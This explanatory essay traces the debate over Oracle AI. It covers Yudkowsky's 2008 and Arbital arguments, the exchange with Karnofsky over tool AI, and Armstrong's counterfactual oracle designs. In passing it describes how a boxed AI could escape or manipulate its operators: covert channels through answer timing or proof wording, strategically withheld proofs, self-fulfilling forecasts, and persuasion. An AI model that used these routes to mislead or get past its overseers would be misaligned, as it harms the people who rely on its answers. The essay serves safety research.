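# Yudkowsky's Arbital pages on Oracles and the argument that an AI that only answers questions is not inherently safe

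## The case against a machine that only answers, 2008 to 2012

An Oracle, in writing about advanced artificial intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Writers usually contrast an Oracle with a Genie, Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks its users give it. If a user wanted a drug, an Oracle would describe the molecule and a Genie would make it. Many proposals also box the Oracle, meaning that its operators isolate it physically and digitally except for a defined output channel, such as a text screen. Boxing limits what an AI can reach, while the Oracle design limits what it is built to do, and an AI could have either restriction without the other.

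Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, earlier the Singularity Institute), argued in 2008, and again around 2015 and 2016, that restricting an AI to answering questions provides less safety than it appears to. The restriction attracts people because a machine that never acts seems to need no carefully engineered goals.

The later writing appeared on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky conceived and a small team built as a successor to Wikipedia. The team hoped to host intuitive explanations of mathematics and, later, structured debates. Its developer reported in *What's up with Arbital?* that too few people would spend the time to write good explanations, and that the debates proved even harder. Yudkowsky kept using the site for his own work on AI alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend. By the time the project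 ended in 2017, he had written about a quarter of a million words there, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. In early 2025 the LessWrong team and MIRI moved the public pages to LessWrong. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, hosts an older mirror.

Arbital's *Oracle* is two sentences long. The first classes Oracles as a kind of Genie, "putatively designed" to give safe answers and do nothing else. The second adds that people often assume Oracles are boxed, and sometimes treat the study of Oracles as the study of boxed ones. The word "putatively" is the only sign of scepticism on the page. The one page beneath it, Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, is an unfinished dialogue about an Oracle that may release only a single checked bit. The sceptic in the dialogue refers to the AI's "goal system" from the first reply, but neither page explains why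 a question-answering machine would have one. Yudkowsky had already explained why in August 2008.

### Answering as a narrow target

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) criticizes both the Oracle design and the style of reasoning behind it. The post belongs to a series about plans for safe AI that people state in everyday terms (happy people smile, so reward the AI for smiles) without specifying any mechanism. Yudkowsky reports that people who reinvent the Oracle usually begin by saying, "It wouldn't need any goals at all. It would just answer questions."

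Yudkowsky replies that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, distil the data from its sensors, choose one response from all possible ones and, on his assumptions, improve its own source code until it is intelligent enough to be worth asking. People overlook this work because they are not aware of it in their own minds. Someone who is asked "What time is it?" and says "7:30" does not feel that any goal was involved or notice everything the answer relied on: a watch bought with money, the skill of turning one's head, and a whole brain shaped by evolution.

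He describes the pressure behind a good answer as a matter of how small a target a process can hit within a large space of possibilities. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post he wrote later in 2008, turns the idea into a number. Take all possible outcomes and rank them by preference. Count those that are at least as good as the outcome the process reached, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The optimization power, in bits, is minus the base-two logarithm of that fraction:

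optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post comparing several such definitions, gives the example of a process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the process has hit a target covering one quarter of the outcomes. That counts as 2 bits, and each further bit halves the target.

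Written answers are far narrower targets than that. Suppose an answer is 100 characters long and uses 27 symbols, the letters of the English alphabet and the space, so that there are 27¹⁰⁰ possible strings. If only one of them is acceptable, hitting it takes 100 × log₂ 27, or about 475 bits. Doing so by chance is as improbable as 475 coin tosses in a row coming up heads. Real questions usually allow many acceptable wordings, but even a trillion acceptable strings would lower the figure by only 40 bits, to about 435.

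It is hard to dispute that good answers to hard questions are rare among possible outputs, and that something must explain how a machine produces them. Yudkowsky then makes the contested claim that the AI "needs a goal of answering questions", and that this goal must give rise to the subgoals of choosing efficient strategies, improving its code, and acquiring the information it lacks.

A high score in bits does not establish that by itself. A pocket calculator that displays the correct ten-digit product, out of ten billion possible displays, scores about 33 bits, and nobody thinks it makes plans. Yudkowsky gives related caveats in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He notes that there is no need to describe a coin as wanting to land heads when one can simply say that it always does. He also remarks that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to do their optimizing only once,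 though the program has to work through every game afresh. A high score is evidence that optimization happened somewhere, but it could have happened in the designers' heads or in the process that produced the system, and it need not be directed at anything beyond the string on the screen.

The step would follow if the system chose among ways of finding answers by predicting how each would affect its accuracy. More computing power and more data would help such a system with almost any hard question. The LessWrong entry gives an extreme case, in which an Oracle might work out that it could answer better if it turned all matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's own example in 2008 was a universe tiled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive quick answers that take little computation. Both examples require an Oracle whose goal concerns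 the future state of the world, such as how many questions get good answers. An Oracle that only ranks candidate replies to the present question, with the computing power it already has, would have no reason to do either thing. Yudkowsky did not show in the post that a sufficiently intelligent AI must have a goal about the future state of the world. A taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, on the same wiki page as the LessWrong entry, settles the matter by definition, since it does not count a question-answering system without goals as an AI.

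### Answers as actions

The rest of the case does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, because an answer affects the world whether or not the AI wanted it to. In the conversation that Yudkowsky reconstructs, the Oracle's defender falls back on sealing the AI in a box, so that it can affect the world only by talking to people. Yudkowsky responds that "human beings are not secure systems". He points to the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. He also asks when the reader last downloaded a security patch for the brain.

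Even an honest Oracle that does not manipulate its users can give them plans whose effects they cannot foresee. Yudkowsky asks whether it would care about those effects as its users do, and warn them if an answer would make them lose something they value. A Friendly AI, his term for an AI with the full range of humane values, would manage the consequences itself, whereas an Oracle leaves that to people using powers they could not have invented, much as politicians control nuclear weapons they could not have designed. Restricting an AI to answering questions also does not remove the engineering problem. If an Oracle can correctly answer a request for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, then building the Oracle was at least as hard as building that AI.

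The defender's last proposal is to write the restriction into the AI's goals by assigning infinite negative utility to any effect on the world except through the legitimate channel. Utility here is a score for outcomes, and the AI picks the action with the highest expected score.

Yudkowsky objects that the AI cannot avoid affecting the world outside, because computation is a physical process. Thinking moves electrons through transistors, and if the computer has a hard drive, the spinning drive's gravity shifts objects outside the room by perhaps the width of a neutron. Chaotic systems such as the weather can amplify shifts of that size into large ones. Every action open to the AI, including sitting idle, therefore scores minus infinity. Lowering the probability of a stray effect does not help, because one chance in a billion of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss. An action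 that almost certainly disturbs nothing gets the same score as one that wrecks the neighbourhood. An instruction to choose the highest score then selects no action in particular, and nothing in the design determines how the machine behaves.

Yudkowsky admits that he picked a silly version of the proposal, though one he had heard people make. A large finite penalty would let the machine rank actions again, but the designers would then have to specify which effects count and how heavily, which is the difficulty he wanted to show. Physics does not divide a machine's effects into separate rays that it could switch off, as people imagine, and it has no category for "the way the programmers meant" a question.

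He argues that giving an Oracle the goal of affecting nothing except through its answers, and having it work as its makers imagine, is a large problem in Friendly AI, though he also writes, "I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle." In the comments he added that Bostrom thought the concept might be important, so he reconsidered it every year or so and asked himself how much safety it would provide. He wanted to call it a "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would still have to do all of the theoretical work.

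The claim about readers is the easiest of these to test, and researchers have now tested it on systems well short of the superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind. In four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems shifted participants' attitudes by 6 percentage points more than the debaters did. They still led by about 4 points after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written at key moments. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the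 average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, about 55 words every minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and that number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing falsehood. Their sense that a speaker had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that speaker's claims that were wrong. Readers are therefore a weak filter for false claims, and limiting the length and speed of an AI's output offers some protection.

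The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A follow-up to the donation experiment after about four and a half months detected no remaining effect on giving.

These systems were instructed to persuade people and tried to do so openly. An Oracle with its own goals would more plausibly slant its answers to questions about other things, which the experiments did not test. They also did not measure how much a far more capable system could influence a single operator whose decision it needed. But Yudkowsky's premise that text alone can change what people do with their money now has experimental support, where before it rested on analogy.

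### The tool AI exchange

The best-known objection to the 2008 argument came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012. Another LessWrong user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's model is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the result changes a setting and looks again. Nothing in the program's design favors tricking the user, because no quantity it is built to maximize depends on what the user does next.

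Karnofsky generalizes this into a distinction between tools and agents. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a human, including the action, its probable results, and the alternatives that scored well. Karnofsky considers it a category error to say that a tool wants something. If it needs more data, it can report that and suggest how to collect it. He distinguishes the tool from the Oracle, which he had seen others discuss as either a hostile agent in a box or an agent with a carefully built desire to be helpful. He also finds Yudkowsky's passage about narrow targets vague, and objects that it does not address the fact that nearly all existing software, some of it very good at what it does, can run as a tool.

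That is a fair criticism of the contested step. Yudkowsky's reply, later in 2012, defends the step less than one might expect and relies on two other points. The first is that Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a loop over all possible actions, which no machine can run for any sizable problem, so the tool must choose where to search. People needed about thirty years of mathematics and purpose-written software to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A tool that outdid humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which goes well beyond scoring routes.

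The second and stronger point concerns the display. A mapping tool can show its reasoning because a person can check a route, but Deep Blue's full explanation for a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can verify by inspection that the protein will fold correctly. The tool must therefore select what to tell people, and its designers must give it a standard for selecting. If the standard is that users end up with accurate beliefs, the tool is choosing outputs for their effect on human minds. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine predicts, with 99.999% reliability, that death is near and unavoidable. The patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no treatment cost. If the outcome is instead scored by how good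 the user finds it, the machine may score higher by telling useful lies.

This argument does not assume that the tool has desires, so Karnofsky's charge of a category error does not refute it. It applies only where people cannot check the answer. Where they can check it easily, as with a route, the tool proposal stands, and much of the later work on Oracles amounts to a search for more such cases. Yudkowsky conceded that a planner that never modifies itself might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that this was so obvious that his institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He also held that building such a planner safely would take nearly the same specialists as building an agent.

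Karnofsky later put less weight on the distinction. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the long version of a September 2016 post, he gives a sociological reason and a technical one. He had expected AI researchers to have something like the tool argument as a reply to the Singularity Institute, but when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drew wide attention, he saw none of them use it. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and thought it might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Deep learning also made the transparency he had relied on look very hard to achieve. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

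Bostrom, with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, published *Thinking Inside the Box*, the fullest study of the subject, in the same year as the exchange. They examined physical isolation, ways of measuring an Oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming an AI to only answer questions, and the psychological weaknesses an Oracle could exploit in the people who question it. They concluded that an Oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

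## The Arbital dialogue, 2015 to 2016: from free answers to one checked bit

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had reviewed many kinds of precaution for an Oracle. Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue adds one precaution after another until its sceptic accepts that the result might be safe.

The dialogue sits under the Oracle page, which uses the qualified phrase "putatively designed". Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, a list of AI types that would suit different strategic situations, omits "putatively" and calls an Oracle a "system designed to safely answer questions". The other entries are an AI that does not improve itself and whose algorithms people fully understand, an autonomous AI that neither needs nor accepts further direction, and the task-directed AI, or Genie. The list therefore treats the Oracle and the Genie as separate types, while the Oracle page makes the Oracle a subtype of Genie.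 If answering a question is a kind of task, building an Oracle involves the general problem of getting an AI to do a task as its users intend.

Arbital dates the last edit of the Oracle page to 16 December 2015, and GreaterWrong's *Strategic AGI typology* gives 30 December for the list. The dialogue is undated, but Arbital gave every page a short code, apparently in order of creation. The site's introductory page, Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), has the code 3d and dates from 30 March 2015. The Oracle page is 6x and the dialogue is 70, three places later, so Yudkowsky probably started both in 2015. Arbital's *Safe but useless*, a later page that restates the final design, has the code 42k, which suggests it was created in the first week of June 2016.

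Alice proposes designs, and Bob, who refers to "the kind of math we do at MIRI", objects to them. Only the first half of the dialogue is finished prose. Alice's third proposal is followed by a reminder to "finish the conversation" and a work-in-progress notice, and after that the speakers exchange lower-case notes, often half a line long. Readers often have to fill in Bob's reasons themselves there.

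### From the Moon to a few bits

Alice begins by proposing an AI that only answers questions. This removes the danger of a machine that people have deliberately equipped to act in the world. Bob replies that the restriction is itself a goal, and a hard one to formalize, so the system's safety depends on how well its designers can give an AI a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else.

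Alice says that building an Oracle must still be easier than building a Genie, and Bob asks how much easier. A Genie with its own nanotechnology could protect people, at least for a time, from other AIs becoming superintelligent, which Bob calls a pivotal achievement. An Oracle gives up some of that ability, and he says the trade would not be worth making if an Oracle were only 0.01% safer than a Genie or 99.9% as difficult to build.

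Suppose the project succeeds with probability *s* × *u*, where *s* is the chance that the AI behaves safely and *u* is the chance that a safe AI ends the danger from other AIs. If the Oracle is 0.01% safer than the Genie, as in Bob's first figure, its *s* is 1.0001 times the Genie's. It is then the better choice only if its *u* is no more than about one part in ten thousand below the Genie's. If the Oracle's *s* were double the Genie's, it would be the better choice as long as its *u* was more than half the Genie's. Bob describes his figures as an extreme example and does not estimate the real ones.

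The model also treats all failures alike, but Alice's next proposal depends on some being easier to recover from than others. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio downlink for its answers. If its goals turn out wrong, it is "stuck on the Moon without any hands". People would survive and could try again, which they might not after a Genie's failure. Bob objects that radio waves leave the chamber and depend on the flow of electrons in the transistors, so the AI may have some influence outside the channel its designers intended. He adds that people cannot think of every strategy open to something much more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky calls this cognitive uncontainability, which *By Editor*, an index of Arbital's pages, explains as our inability to "hold all of an agent's possibilities inside our own minds".

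Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware or the layers, so it would not know enough to connect anything it controls with the waves leaving the chamber. She asks whether a tiny change in those waves could really end the world. The finished text stops at her question. In the notes, Bob leaves it unanswered and raises a different danger, that the AI "can manipulate the human" who reads its answers.

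The change of subject is sensible. Cognitive uncontainability is a reason to distrust any list of blocked escape routes, but it doesn't identify a particular route, and someone could raise it against any design. The message the operators want to receive is a more definite problem, because they intend to let it out and act on it, however well they seal everything else.

Alice responds by proposing to tell the AI nothing about humans. The AI would then start without a model of its reader, but Bob thinks it might deduce a great deal from its own code, which people wrote for their own purposes. Any question they ask would give it more evidence. The precaution also limits what they can ask, since an AI that knows nothing about people cannot advise them on their affairs.

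So Alice limits the answer to a few bits, which leaves no room for a persuasive message. Bob objects that there is a "timing problem". An AI that chooses when to answer can send information through the delay. If it can answer yes or no at any second within an hour, it has 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 different messages to choose from, or almost 13 bits where the designers meant to allow one. Alice proposes timing the answer. If the equipment releases it at a fixed moment whatever the AI does, the AI can't use the delay to send extra information.

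The remaining problem is the meaning of the answer. Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its predicament with AI. A single bit is too short to contain an argument, but the operators intend to follow it and cannot check it, so an AI with the wrong goals can name the policy that serves them. If people wrote both policies, the damage is limited, because the AI can do no worse than pick the worse one. That limit is reassuring only if the operators already know that neither policy is disastrous, and a long series of such questions would give the AI a much larger choice.

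### Coordination with a later AI

Alice trusts the bit because, she says, the AI "can't coordinate with future AIs", whereas humans are honorable. She seems to mean that a boxed AI could rely on people to keep a bargain but not on a later AI to return a favour, and so would gain nothing by helping to create one. Bob answers that the AI "can totally coordinate" and that "we have proof thereof", but he cites nothing.

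He is probably alluding to mathematical results about programs that read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. This is an inference, but Arbital did have a page on the subject, called *Modal combat*. One such program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, given enough room to search, because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the programs find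 the proof and cooperate. The programs don't have to be copies or communicate beforehand, as long as each can prove the relevant facts about the other.

A boxed AI would lack most of what makes this work. The later AI does not exist yet, so the boxed AI could not read its source code and would have to predict what sort of program somebody will eventually write. The later AI would need to know how the boxed AI made its decision, perhaps after the operators had destroyed the boxed AI. For any bargain to matter, the boxed AI would also have to work out which answer makes the later AI's arrival more likely. Very capable AIs might manage some of this by prediction, but a theorem about two programs with full access to each other does not prove that they could, so Bob's "totally" is stronger than the mathematics supports.

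Bob's conclusion does not depend on coordination. An AI whose goals concern the outside world may prefer the future that follows from one of the two policies, without any bargain. Coordination matters only as a reply to Alice's claim that the AI would have nothing to gain by lying. Without it, Bob can still say that the operators do not know what the AI would gain and have no independent check on its advice.

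### What the proof checker adds

In Alice's last design, people fix a list of theorems in advance, and the AI writes proofs of them in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard list of axioms from which most of mathematics follows. A verifier checks the proofs and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work", but immediately calls it useless.

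A proof in ZF is a finite list of formulas that ends with the theorem. Each formula must either be an axiom or follow from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of logic. One axiom is that two sets with the same members are the same set. A typical rule is that B follows from A and "if A then B". A checker compares each line with the axioms, the rules and the lines above it, which requires no understanding of the subject. The proof assistant Isabelle does this checking for IsarMathLib, a library of formally verified mathematics based on ZF.

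Finding a proof is harder than checking one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, strings that are 1,000 symbols long. A mathematician or an AI needs some insight to avoid searching them blindly, while a checker only has to read the one string it receives. As *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* recounts, complexity theorists have shown that limited verifiers can correctly judge provers with far more computing power, in some cases by questioning them. Alice's verifier asks no questions, so the AI learns nothing from it.

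In the two-policy design, the AI chose between 0 and 1 directly. Here the checker determines the bit, and the AI can get a 1 only by supplying a valid proof, which is impossible for a sentence that has none. The AI's motives don't affect whether line 40 of a proof follows from lines 12 and 31. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on the same property in a much more ambitious plan for AI safety, in which people check proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them".

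A "yes" still depends on the formal sentence expressing what its authors meant and on ZF being consistent. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains. If ZF is consistent and proves that no whole number has some property that a calculation can test, then that claim is true. If there were a counterexample, a calculation in ZF could confirm it, and ZF would then prove both the claim and its negation.

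The checker must also work correctly on input from an adversary. This is a practical concern for users of Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs whose foundations differ from ZF. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, a tool for checking submitted Lean proofs, guards against submissions that add their own axioms, exploit faulty proof-writing routines or use programming features to alter the environment in which the check runs. Submissions from an untrusted superintelligence would be far more dangerous, which is a reason to make the checker as small as possible and give it no other features.

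Alice does not explain the thermite, but it is probably there to stop anything except the bit from getting out. The proof may be an enormous text by an untrusted author, who could encode other information in choices of wording and order that don't affect its validity. Anyone who recovered the proof from the verifier's memory could then receive that information, which the design was meant to prevent. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes the same arrangement without the thermite, in which the checker discards the proof and outputs one bit.

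### What silence can still do

The guarantee works in only one direction. As Arbital acknowledges, an AI in this position could strategically fail to report that a theorem is provable. The AI gets a 0 whenever it sends no valid proof, so the operators cannot tell whether it withheld a proof, failed to find one, ran out of time or faced a sentence that ZF does not prove.

Such sentences exist even about simple machines. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Scott Aaronson reported that he and Adam Yedidia had built an explicit Turing machine, an idealized computer, with 7,918 internal states. The machine runs forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent, but ZF cannot prove that it does, even with the axiom of choice added. If someone submitted the sentence "this machine runs forever", even a perfectly honest AI would have to leave the checker's output at 0.

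Operators could submit each theorem together with its negation. A 1 for the negation would refute the theorem, and if ZF is consistent, the AI could never obtain a 1 for both. A cooperative AI could therefore give definite answers in some cases where it would otherwise have returned no proof, but an unwilling AI could still withhold both proofs.

The AI can still influence people by choosing which proofs to send. If people submit ten theorems and the AI can prove all of them, it can send or withhold each proof, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of disclosure to choose from. If some patterns would lead researchers towards a dangerous project, the AI can choose one for that reason, and every "yes" it gives will still be true. By the 2008 measure of optimization power, the AI has at most 10 bits of choice, compared with the 475 bits needed to specify one particular 100-character answer.

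Fixed timing matters here too, because if the AI could also choose the order in which the positive answers appeared, the number of possible disclosures would rise from 1,024 to 9,864,101, or about 23 bits. The operators could instead cut the number to two by having the equipment report a single "yes" only when all ten proofs pass, but then failure on one hard theorem would hide success on the other nine. Alternatively, they could resolve to draw no conclusions from silence. This would be difficult to keep to because a field naturally moves towards problems that someone has solved.

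An AI gains little from choosing among 1,024 patterns if it does not know what people will do with each one. Alice's earlier precaution therefore suits this design better than her two-policy question, because an AI can prove theorems about sets without any information about humans. It might still infer something from the list of theorems, particularly if they concern the design of AIs.

The limit also depends on people choosing the theorems. Near the end of the notes, Alice asks whether the AI could suggest some, for example by showing the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors which keep its goals. Bob says this would give it "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence future AI design. A suggested theorem can contain a whole framework for building an AI, and a valid proof shows only that the framework has the stated property. Bob worries about traps in decision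 theory that this property does not exclude, such as Pascal's Mugging, in which an agent gives in to an extremely improbable threat or promise because the stakes are so large.

### The comparison with a SAT solver

Below the dialogue, readers discuss whether set theory is the best illustration. One commenter, unnamed like the others in GreaterWrong's mirror, writes that the provability box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for variable values that make a logical formula true. For example, the formula "(*x* or *y*) and not *x*" is true when *x* is false and *y* is true. The commenter prefers this comparison because it is more familiar and closer to practice.

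The equivalence holds for proofs up to a fixed length. A few true-or-false variables can represent each symbol in a string of, say, a million symbols. A checker is a simple program, so one can write its operation as a formula in those variables, with some extra ones for intermediate steps, that is true exactly when the checker accepts the string. A SAT solver that satisfies the formula has found a proof. Conversely, if a formula has a solution, there is a short proof of that in ZF, taking a few steps per symbol, which writes the solution down and evaluates the formula. "Constant factor" is loose, since the translated problem can grow faster than the original, but the growth is modest compared with the computation the search requires.

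The comparison fails without a limit on proof length. A SAT solver could in principle try every combination of values and stop, but no such procedure can always determine whether a sentence has a proof of any length. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* points out that a device which always answered that question would be as powerful as one that could tell whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. A physical box has finite time and memory, so the version with a length limit is the relevant one for Alice's purposes.

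A reader of the Oracle page had made a related complaint that "oracle" already meant a black box that instantly solves a decision problem in computer science, and had nothing to do with answering questions in ordinary language. The ZF device is closer to that older meaning than Bostrom's Oracle is, but a computer scientist's oracle is always right, while Alice's box is reliable only when it outputs a 1.

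The same box would work for any problem in the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check efficiently. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the idea this way and calls the result an NP-Oracle AI. In a reply under the dialogue, a commenter accepts that the idea generalizes but defends the set-theory example, arguing that readers can more easily imagine knowing that a theorem is true without seeing its proof than knowing that a formula has a solution without seeing the solution.

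Another comment questions whether hiding the solution makes any difference. If the AI always does its best to answer, people can ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1, or one that starts with 0, and then extend the confirmed prefix one bit at a time. Suppose the only solution to a three-variable formula is 101. The box confirms that a solution starts with 1, does not confirm 11, confirms 10, does not confirm 100, and confirms 101. With *n* variables this takes at most 2*n* questions, so people can recover a thousand-variable solution in at most 2,000. They could use the same method to extract the full text of a proof that the box was supposed to hide.

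If an AI is honest and never misses a solution, the questions determine the result, so asking about 1 before 0 at every step always leads to the same solution. An AI that can stay silent can instead pick any valid solution, confirm the beginnings that lead to it, and not answer when asked about the others. The checker would certify every step, but the operators would end up with a text that the AI had selected from all the valid ones. The commenter recognized this problem, noting that an AI that sometimes declines to answer "can cause trouble anyway".

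## Oracles redesigned to have no reason to manipulate, 2017 to 2025

Alice made her Oracle safer by restricting its output more and more, until it could give only one bit. Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the 2012 study of Oracles, later worked on the AI's motives instead. If an Oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, it may be safe to let it answer in full.

Even in ordinary forecasting, an Oracle rewarded for accuracy can do well either by predicting events or by causing them. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, imagine asking an AI for the price of a stock in a week's time. Traders who see the answer will act on it, which may move the price and make the forecast wrong. Their reaction can also make a forecast right. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence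 and cause the bankruptcy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use a simple model of this effect. A company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the Oracle's forecast. If the company would have made 6, a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The only forecast *p* that comes true satisfies *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 10.5. An Oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would learn to announce 10.5, which would raise the profit by 75% even though the Oracle was not rewarded for raising it.

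Some questions have several possible answers, each of which would become true if the Oracle gave it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will read the reply. Either 10% or 90% would be correct once announced. Since both answers would be accurate, any other preference the Oracle has can determine which one it gives, and therefore the company's chances.

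### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer. The operators ask about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a share price, and the Oracle gives an answer *o*. A random event *E*, which has a small probability, determines what happens next. If *E* occurs, the equipment hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and pays a reward according to how close the answer was. If *E* does not occur, the Oracle receives zero and the operators shut it down, and only then do they read what it wrote. The reward is

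*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if *E* occurs and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign.

Suppose *E* has a probability of 1%, and that if nobody sees a forecast the price will be 80 or 120 with equal chance. An answer of 100 is off by 20 either way, so its expected reward is 0.01 × −400 = −4. An answer of 120 is right half the time and off by 40 the other half, so its expected reward is 0.01 × −800 = −8. Publishing a forecast of 120 might well push the price to 120, but that doesn't help the Oracle, because it gets no reward when people read its answer. Its best answer is therefore 100, the expected price if nobody sees the forecast.

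In this example, the Oracle's reward is negative whenever its answer is hidden and zero whenever it is published, so an Oracle that could influence the draw would try to prevent *E*. Adding a large bonus to the score would make it try to cause *E* instead. The Oracle must therefore be unable to influence either the draw or the equipment that measures the outcome.

Everitt and colleagues, then at DeepMind, analyse the design with a causal influence diagram. The diagram's nodes represent an AI's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world, and its arrows run from causes to effects. In an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the system can raise its reward by changing the world. A counterfactual oracle always lacks one of these arrows. If people read its answer, its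 reward is fixed and does not depend on the state of the world. If the answer stays hidden, it cannot affect the world. Either way, the Oracle cannot raise its reward by using its answer to change the world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the published ones, because publication changed the profits, as with the company that was heading for a profit of 6 and made 7.8. Heitzig objects that such answers describe "the wrong world", since anyone who asks a question intends to read the reply. This matters less to an official deciding whether to issue a flood warning, who wants to know how many people would be in danger without one, than to an investor, who wants to know the price that will actually occur.

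Heitzig instead proposes that the Oracle report a range, set by a rule fixed in advance so that the Oracle has no choice to make. In simple cases the range runs from the value expected without any forecast to the value reached by repeatedly feeding each forecast's result back in as the next forecast. For the company above, the values go 6, 7.8, 8.88 and approach 10.5, so the answer would be "between 6 and 10.5". This answer stays true after people read it, but is much less precise.

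A counterfactual Oracle can give long answers, and answer several questions at once if the operators add up the scores. The questions must be about things that the equipment can measure without human judgement. Asking whether a medical treatment works is informative only if somebody will test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The operators must not ask a second Oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first could anticipate this, and would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second Oracle's answer.

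### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the Oracle to a list they drew up beforehand, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. The Oracle's reward is episodic, so it optimizes only the score for its current answer, and the episode ends when it receives that score. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that were individually harmless but dangerous together.

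Suppose people ask an Oracle which of five stocks will do best next week. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, the Oracle's reward is (5 − *r*)/4 if the stock it chose finishes in place *r*, so the reward is 1 for the winner, 0.5 for the third-placed stock and 0 for the last. People trade on the answer before the equipment scores it, so a self-fulfilling prophecy is possible again. The design is suitable when publishing the answer would not change which answer is best, but not when naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the Oracle would then be choosing the outcome.

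Since people see the Oracle's answer and its results, they can score the answer by their own judgement. For example, to find the most promising of several research projects, they could fund the Oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the Oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. A counterfactual oracle could not easily answer this question, because no automatic instrument measures the quality of research.

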